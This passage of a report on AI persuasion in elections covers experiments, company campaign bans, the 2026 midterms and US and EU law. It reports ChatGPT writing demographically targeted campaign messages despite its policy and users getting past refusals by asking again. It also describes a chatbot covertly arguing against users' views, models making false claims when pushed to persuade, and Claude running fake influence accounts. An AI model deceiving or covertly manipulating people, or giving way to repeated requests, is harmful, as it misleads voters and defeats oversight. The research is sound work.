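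Tailoring can appear to work better than it does, depending on what it is compared with. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested donation appeals that were matched to the reader, mismatched or generic. Mismatched appeals did worst in both of its studies, but matched appeals beat generic ones in only one. Comparing only matched and mismatched appeals would have shown a benefit from tailoring in both. Bad data could also hurt a campaign, since a letter that mistakes a childless woman for a mother may do worse than a generic leaflet.

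The gain in conversations may also be small because chatbots learn about people as they talk. Even without a voter file, a chatbot can respond when someone mentions a worry about school closures. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots with a plain prompt scored higher for using tailored messages than for hedging or discussing trade-offs. The 0.43 points may therefore measure only the value of knowing about someone beforehand. An email can't adapt this way, but Argyle and colleagues found that microtargeted messages were not clearly better than generic ones either, so the gain for email is probably small too.

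In these experiments, the researchers assigned each person an issue and tested different ways of arguing about it. Campaigns mostly tailor by choosing the issue, and the experiments didn't measure the effect of that choice. A woman with no interest in pensions might ignore a brilliant letter about them but read a dull one about her daughter's school. The effect of choosing the issue could be much larger than 0.43 points.

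### Accuracy falls as persuasion rises

Chatbots persuade mainly by supplying many factual claims, and their claims tend to be less accurate when they make more of them. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. When they told a newer version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, it became more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot with all the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

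The errors don't seem to make the messages more persuasive. Telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more convincing. David Rand, who worked on both the UK study and the one by Lin and colleagues, told Science News that a bot that needs a million facts will "run out of good ones". Voters may not notice the false claims. In the 2026 experiments, whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

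Lin and colleagues also found that models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones in all three countries, even though the researchers had told the models to stick to facts. Conservative campaigns that trust a chatbot's draft may therefore run a greater risk of publishing something false.

The same ability can correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand showed in 2024 that talking to a chatbot could lastingly reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models talk to 3,996 Americans and argue for or against a conspiracy theory that each person was unsure about. Models allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Telling them to give only accurate information made them far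 worse at promoting conspiracies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to promote one. Accuracy instructions and refusals can therefore prevent some of the harm without a ban on persuasion.

### From experiment to election

Unlike voters, participants in these experiments agree to take part and are paid for finishing. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) explains that persuasion requires a person to receive a message and then accept it. Survey experiments measure acceptance, but they largely guarantee that participants receive the message.

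Suppose that a campaign texts 100,000 voters an invitation to chat with its bot. If 3% have a real conversation and shift by 5 points on average, the average shift across all recipients is 0.03 × 5 = 0.15 points. Adding the 0.43 points from tailoring to the effect of each conversation raises that average to only 0.16. But if a tailored invitation persuades 4% to talk instead of 3%, the average rises to 0.20. Tailoring may therefore have more effect by getting voters to talk than by making the conversation more persuasive, and experiments that pay people to take part can't detect this.

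The real figure could be lower, because people who answer a campaign's texts may already support it. Unwanted contact can also annoy voters. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in the US and UK imagined a campaigner or a chatbot trying to change their mind. The paper reports that both the attempt to persuade and the use of AI made their reactions more negative.

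The effect shrinks further over time. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign that held its conversations in January would lose most of the benefit by a November election.

In the best test of everyday exposure, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point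 on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

The 21 points describe the share of people giving an answer, so they aren't comparable with the average shifts on a 100-point scale. The gap between the two methods is still striking, and may be partly because people seldom raise economic policy with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, since a chatbot can't force anyone into a political argument. Their result is less informative about campaign emails, which arrive whether or not the voter has raised the subject.

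An earlier field experiment adds little reliable evidence. Researchers at the University of Zurich used undisclosed AI accounts to debate users of a Reddit forum without their consent. They halted the work after an ethical backlash, and their findings appear only in an unpublished extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

Sceptics think this gap between surveys and ordinary life explains why the predicted disruption of elections hasn't appeared. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who wrote *Don't Panic Yet* with Sacha Altay, accepts that AI can persuade but thinks turning that ability into real influence may be harder. Tadepalli goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). He points out that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use models that out-argue experts, yet he finds no evidence of their persuasion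 working outside studies.

The 2024 elections partly support the sceptics. An AI effect of 5 or 10 points across a whole electorate would have been hard to miss, and nobody has shown one. But election results can't reveal a shift of 0.15 points, because there is no identical electorate without AI to compare them with. Those elections also came before the models that beat champion debaters, and before campaigns tried AI texting in the 2026 midterms, as CBS News reported.

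Small shifts can also decide close races. If the 0.15 points in the example meant that 150 recipients (0.15%) switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would move by 300 votes. That would be irrelevant in most Senate races but enough to win some local ones. If the opposing campaign used a similar chatbot, much of the advantage would cancel out.

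## Whether company bans work, and what the law adds

OpenAI has used its campaign ban to shut down a few conspicuous products, but ChatGPT has often kept writing the messages the ban forbids. US law adds little, because most of its rules on AI in elections concern faked images, voices and video. EU law goes further and limits the use of personal data to target political messages online.

### OpenAI's enforcement from 2023 to 2026

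In spring 2023 OpenAI told FiscalNote, a Washington company that supplies data to lobbyists, that it couldn't advertise ChatGPT for politics. FiscalNote then deleted its claim that it would use ChatGPT to raise productivity in the lobbying and advocacy industry, according to Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics*. OpenAI did not object to another FiscalNote product, which used ChatGPT to coach advocacy groups on their email campaigns. OpenAI also said it was building a classifier to flag requests for large volumes of text about elections or lobbying.

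That August the Washington Post asked ChatGPT for a message encouraging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Donald Trump. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* reports that ChatGPT immediately wrote one promising to "prioritize economic growth, job creation, and a safe environment for your family". A classifier that looked for volume would have missed this request for a single message. But OpenAI's policy at the time also banned material aimed at specific demographics, and nothing enforced that ban.

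OpenAI's best-known enforcement action came in January 2024, when it cut off the AI start-up Delphi's access a few days before the New Hampshire primary. Delphi had built Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated Representative Dean Phillips, who was running against Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination. Its client was a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited money on an election but must act independently of the candidate. Dean.Bot broke two rules that OpenAI had just restated, one against campaign applications and one against chatbots that pretend to be candidates. The super PAC planned to try again with an open-source model, according to The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*.

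CNN's *Mayor AI?* (2024) reported that in June 2024 OpenAI shut down tools behind two AI "candidates". One was VIC, a customized chatbot that a resident of Cheyenne, Wyoming, had entered in the race for mayor. FiscalNote, Dean.Bot and VIC had all sought publicity, so OpenAI could find them without monitoring private requests, but a campaign volunteer who asks ChatGPT for ten emails is much harder to notice.

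Later tests suggest that OpenAI's controls on such private requests improved but remained unreliable. After OpenAI restated its ban in 2024, the Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription to make personalized campaign ads in about five minutes. The Washington Post tested ChatGPT again in the summer of 2026, according to long extracts that Slashdot published from its article. In late July and early August, ChatGPT wrote several fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran running for office. Weeks later it refused the same prompt, saying it couldn't target a demographic group. It also wrote a candidate's fundraising email, then refused to write it later the same day.

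These tests used too few prompts to measure how often ChatGPT refuses. They do show that a user who gets a refusal can sometimes succeed by asking again, so the ban is weakest against people determined to get around it.

### Campaigns in the 2026 midterms

OpenAI allows internal work such as planning, so the 39 congressional candidates who reported paying for an OpenAI subscription did not necessarily break its rules. But two of them wrote in their filings that they used the subscription for advertising, which the Post treated as a breach. A third candidate disclosed using AI to draft and personalize messages or to create synthetic media, but did not name the software.

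About 30 political committees and parties also reported payments to OpenAI. The Republican National Committee spent the most, roughly $9,700. Such small sums are a poor measure of use, since a single subscription can produce hundreds of drafts.

Political consultants told the Post that the filings understate how many campaigns use AI to write to voters. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, said campaigns mostly use it for emails, ad copy and scripts, but that "no one is going to go around saying, 'I'm using AI.'" Voters tend to trust a message less when they know AI wrote it, which gives campaigns a reason to keep quiet. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 57% of consultants said they used AI for work every day, up from 34% a year earlier, though mainly for internal tasks.

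Republican campaigns have adopted AI faster than Democratic ones, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). If they also rely on it more for writing to voters, strict enforcement of OpenAI's ban would hurt them more, even though its terms are the same for both parties.

Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) points out that Trump's 2016 campaign publicly dismissed data-driven methods while relying heavily on digital advertising, and that outsiders learned of this reliance only afterwards. The most important uses of AI in the midterms may likewise not come to light until 2027 or later.

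One candidate did describe his methods in detail. David Kloiber, a Democrat running for Congress in Kentucky, sent tens of thousands of voters individually written letters, as Government Technology's *Congressional Candidate Uses AI to Write to Thousands* reports. Kloiber and a friend built an app that worked in four steps:

1. It collected details about each voter from voter files and internet searches.
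2. It replaced the voter's name with a number before passing the details to the AI.
3. The AI wrote a letter in Kloiber's style and tied it to one of the bills he planned to file.
4. The system put the name and identifying details back.

One recipient, who translates ancient Greek tragedies and runs a book giveaway, got a letter that praised her for both. She found it "funny and quirky" but still planned to choose between two of Kloiber's rivals. Another recipient's letter thanked his wife for her service as a nurse, a job she had never held. He announced that he would support one of those rivals. Kloiber had written the app a code of conduct that stressed truthfulness, but neither he nor his friend checked every letter. His experience supports the earlier objection that staff can't review so many individually tailored messages.

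### Chatbots that text voters

Several firms now sell chatbots that text voters for a campaign. A person usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when the voter replies (Javaid 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). Convos, one of these firms, advises campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. Its chatbot answers replies within 30 seconds in any language. By July 2026, Convos had signed up roughly half of the 100 campaigns it was aiming for that year.

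Even a candidate who dislikes AI may find chatbots hard to resist. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, proposed a law to limit data centers and called himself "personally pretty against AI", but his team used chatbots to text voters. He told CBS News that he saw them as another way to make people feel that the campaign was listening. Some campaigns use the same kind of chatbot to change people's minds.

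CBS says only that the models behind these services are the same kind of technology as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. A service that ran on OpenAI's models would break OpenAI's ban on public-facing campaign chatbots, while Anthropic's current policy allows them if they do not hide that they are AI. Akillion's clients can run their own models, which may put them outside both companies' control.

Few recipients have long conversations. Vector Political told Javaid it had sent 2.5 million texts by July and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about 1 for every 100 texts. The firm also says 5% to 10% of people reply, and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. The figures are consistent if Vector counts only the longer exchanges as conversations.

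The numbers from Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election are similar. Defend Our Courts, a group aligned with Democrats, hired Convos to text undecided voters in support of Chris Taylor. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9%. Taylor won by a large margin, but without a comparison group, her win doesn't show that the texts helped. Even if each person who replied moved 5 points towards her, the average shift among everyone texted would be only about 0.05 points.

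The Wisconsin chatbot introduced itself as "a virtual assistant". Convos encourages its clients to disclose the AI but doesn't require it, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. The company's co-founder says some people have longer conversations when they know they are talking to an AI, though he calls the evidence anecdotal. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, thinks using generative AI to communicate with voters is unethical. He thinks a disclaimer would make the practice much better but would defeat the original purpose of texting. Justice has a commercial interest in the question because he sells a competing service.

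### What Anthropic's figures measure

To estimate how often people break its election rules, Anthropic analyzed 250,000 conversations from a single week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). About 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer app, concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% of conversations broke the rules. If the second figure refers to the whole sample, it represents about five conversations, so the true rate could easily be half or double that.

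Political use of Claude.ai rose as the 2026 midterms approached. On Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), which describes misuse as still rare. For 2024, Anthropic reported that less than 1% of conversations touched on elections and that a small proportion of those broke its rules.

The low rate shows that few users of the consumer app ask for obviously forbidden political work. It is much weaker evidence about campaigns, because the shares come from Claude.ai, and a texting firm would normally connect its own software to a model through the API. Each conversation also counts once, whether it produced one rude post or the template for 40,000 emails. Anthropic's rules in October already allowed ordinary campaign writing, so an honest message to suburban women would probably not have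 counted as a violation.

### Covert influence operations

Since 2024, OpenAI has published regular reports on covert influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. Its May 2024 report described five, linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company. None scored above 2 on a six-level scale of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. That August, OpenAI banned accounts belonging to an Iranian operation that wrote about the US presidential election. Most of the operation's social media posts had attracted few or no likes, shares or comments.

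In 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operator that used Claude to manage more than 100 fake accounts for several clients. Claude wrote comments and decided when an account should like or share someone else's post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their content went viral.

Anthropic cited such operations as a reason for rewriting its policy in October 2026. In *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, Tisler (2026) treats threat reports from technology firms and independent monitors as a glimpse of how foreign adversaries are changing tactics. These reports are incomplete because a company can report only the operations it catches, and the ones it misses may be more skillful.

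AI may be more effective for campaigns than it was for these operations, which reached few people. A campaign has a known candidate, a list of phone numbers and the money to use it, while a new fake account has no followers. Company rules are also harder to enforce against campaigns. A covert operation leaves traces, such as many accounts with a single operator, and breaks every major company's rules whatever its messages say. A campaign that signs its messages leaves no such traces, and only some companies object to what it is doing.

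### Open-weight models and other ways around a ban

Critics of company bans argue that they only push campaigns towards open-weight models. The super PAC behind Dean.Bot planned to make this switch as soon as it lost access to OpenAI. Semafor made a broader objection in 2023, predicting that other companies would gladly sell political customers the same kind of AI. Hackenburg and colleagues also found in their 2025 experiments that extra training can make open models more persuasive.

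Kloiber's letters show how cheap the switch can be. He and his friend built their app with OpenClaw, free software for making AI agents, and generated the letters mostly on a custom-built computer with a gaming graphics card. He put the energy cost at about $500. The whole campaign cost a little under $50,000, much of which presumably went on printing and postage. No AI company could easily have stopped him, though he didn't say he worked this way because of a ban.

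Supporters of bans reply that added cost and inconvenience still reduce use. Kloiber had the time to build the app and a friend who could help, which most school board candidates don't have. Delay can also matter. The super PAC lost its chatbot days before a primary, and Phillips left the race in early March, so even a successful replacement would have been useful for only a few weeks.

The reply is convincing for campaigns that would have to do the technical work themselves, but weaker for those that can hire a specialist firm, which can set up an open-weight model once and sell the result to 100 campaigns. Most campaigns don't even need an open-weight model, because a volunteer whom ChatGPT refuses can repeat the request or, since November 2026, take it to Claude. As long as major companies disagree, OpenAI's ban probably affects which product a campaign uses more than whether it uses AI.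 The ban would prevent more of this work if the other large companies adopted it and enforced it consistently, but that would also concentrate power over political speech, as free-speech advocates fear.

### US law

No federal law specifically restricts using AI to write honest, tailored campaign messages. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, considered new rules on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. In 2024 it decided that its existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" already covered such uses of AI, the Times News of Pennsylvania reports. This narrow ban mainly stops candidates from falsely claiming to speak for an opponent in a damaging way, and anyone from raising money by falsely claiming to represent a candidate.

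Individual tailoring may weaken an older federal rule. Political committees must state who paid for an email when they send more than 500 "substantially similar" copies, and a comparable threshold applies to mailings by post. For mailings, the FEC's definition of "substantially similar" covers letters that differ only in minor details such as the recipient's name, job or location. It is less clear whether the definition covers 40,000 letters that an AI wrote separately, each with different arguments. A campaign could avoid the doubt by including the statement anyway.

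In January 2024, a robocall imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. The next month, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use them. The FCC later fined the political consultant behind the call $6 million. The ruling concerns voices, so it doesn't cover a text message just because a chatbot wrote it. Texts from automatic dialing systems also require consent, but in 2021 the Supreme Court defined those systems so narrowly that many campaign texting services fall outside the rule.

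At least 29 states restrict AI in campaign ads, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), which cites the National Conference of State Legislatures. Most of these laws only require a label on ads that show a candidate doing or saying something they never did or said. Many apply only when the sender means to harm a candidate. Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a period before an election. Kloiber probably broke no state law by leaving an AI disclaimer off his letters, because Kentucky's rules cover only manipulated audio or video that imitates a real person.

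Courts have limited some of the stricter laws. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on deceptive election deepfakes. The judge found that the first, which banned them, violated the First Amendment. The second, which required large platforms to block them, conflicted with the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Elon Musk's social network X sued to overturn Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes the same year. If courts reject bans on faked videos, a ban on truthful political letters aimed at suburban women would be even less likely to survive.

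Disclosure rules are easier to defend, and a few already cover campaign chatbots. Javaid reports that campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell people in the first message if a virtual assistant is texting them, and that New Jersey was considering a similar rule in July 2026. These rules help a voter decide whether to trust the conversation, but they don't limit what information the chatbot may have about her or how it may tailor its arguments.

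### EU law

The European Union regulates the targeting itself through Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025. An advertiser may use personal data to aim an online political ad at particular people only if it collected the data from them directly and they explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, it may not use sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion, health or political opinions to profile people.

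A party in the EU could therefore email a message to women in their 40s who had given it their age and agreed to political targeting. It could not buy their data from a broker, or select women whose donations suggested conservative views. The regulation exempts newsletters to members and subscribers, but only if the party doesn't use personal data to choose who receives which message, so a party that asks a chatbot to rewrite its newsletter for each reader's interests probably can't rely on the exemption. The targeting rules apply to online advertising, so they would not cover printed letters like Kloiber's, although general data protection law would.

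Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU, and Meta followed in July 2025. Both blamed the regulation's operational demands and legal uncertainty. Parties can still post on their own pages, but they have lost two of the largest channels for paid targeting. Email and messaging may now appeal to them more, and chatbots make it especially easy to write tailored text for those channels.

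The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. Their makers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. A chatbot that texts voters would fall into this category. The category excludes systems whose output voters don't encounter directly, such as tools that organize a campaign's logistics.

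Drafting tools are harder to classify, because voters do read the text but staff may rewrite it first. The classification depends largely on what the maker intends the system for. OpenAI forbids campaign messaging, so ChatGPT is probably not high-risk on this ground, but a firm that built a campaign chatbot on the same model would take on the duties itself.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement, and in spring 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for this category. A simpler duty has applied since August 2026, as originally planned. Companies that make chatbots for the EU market must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious.
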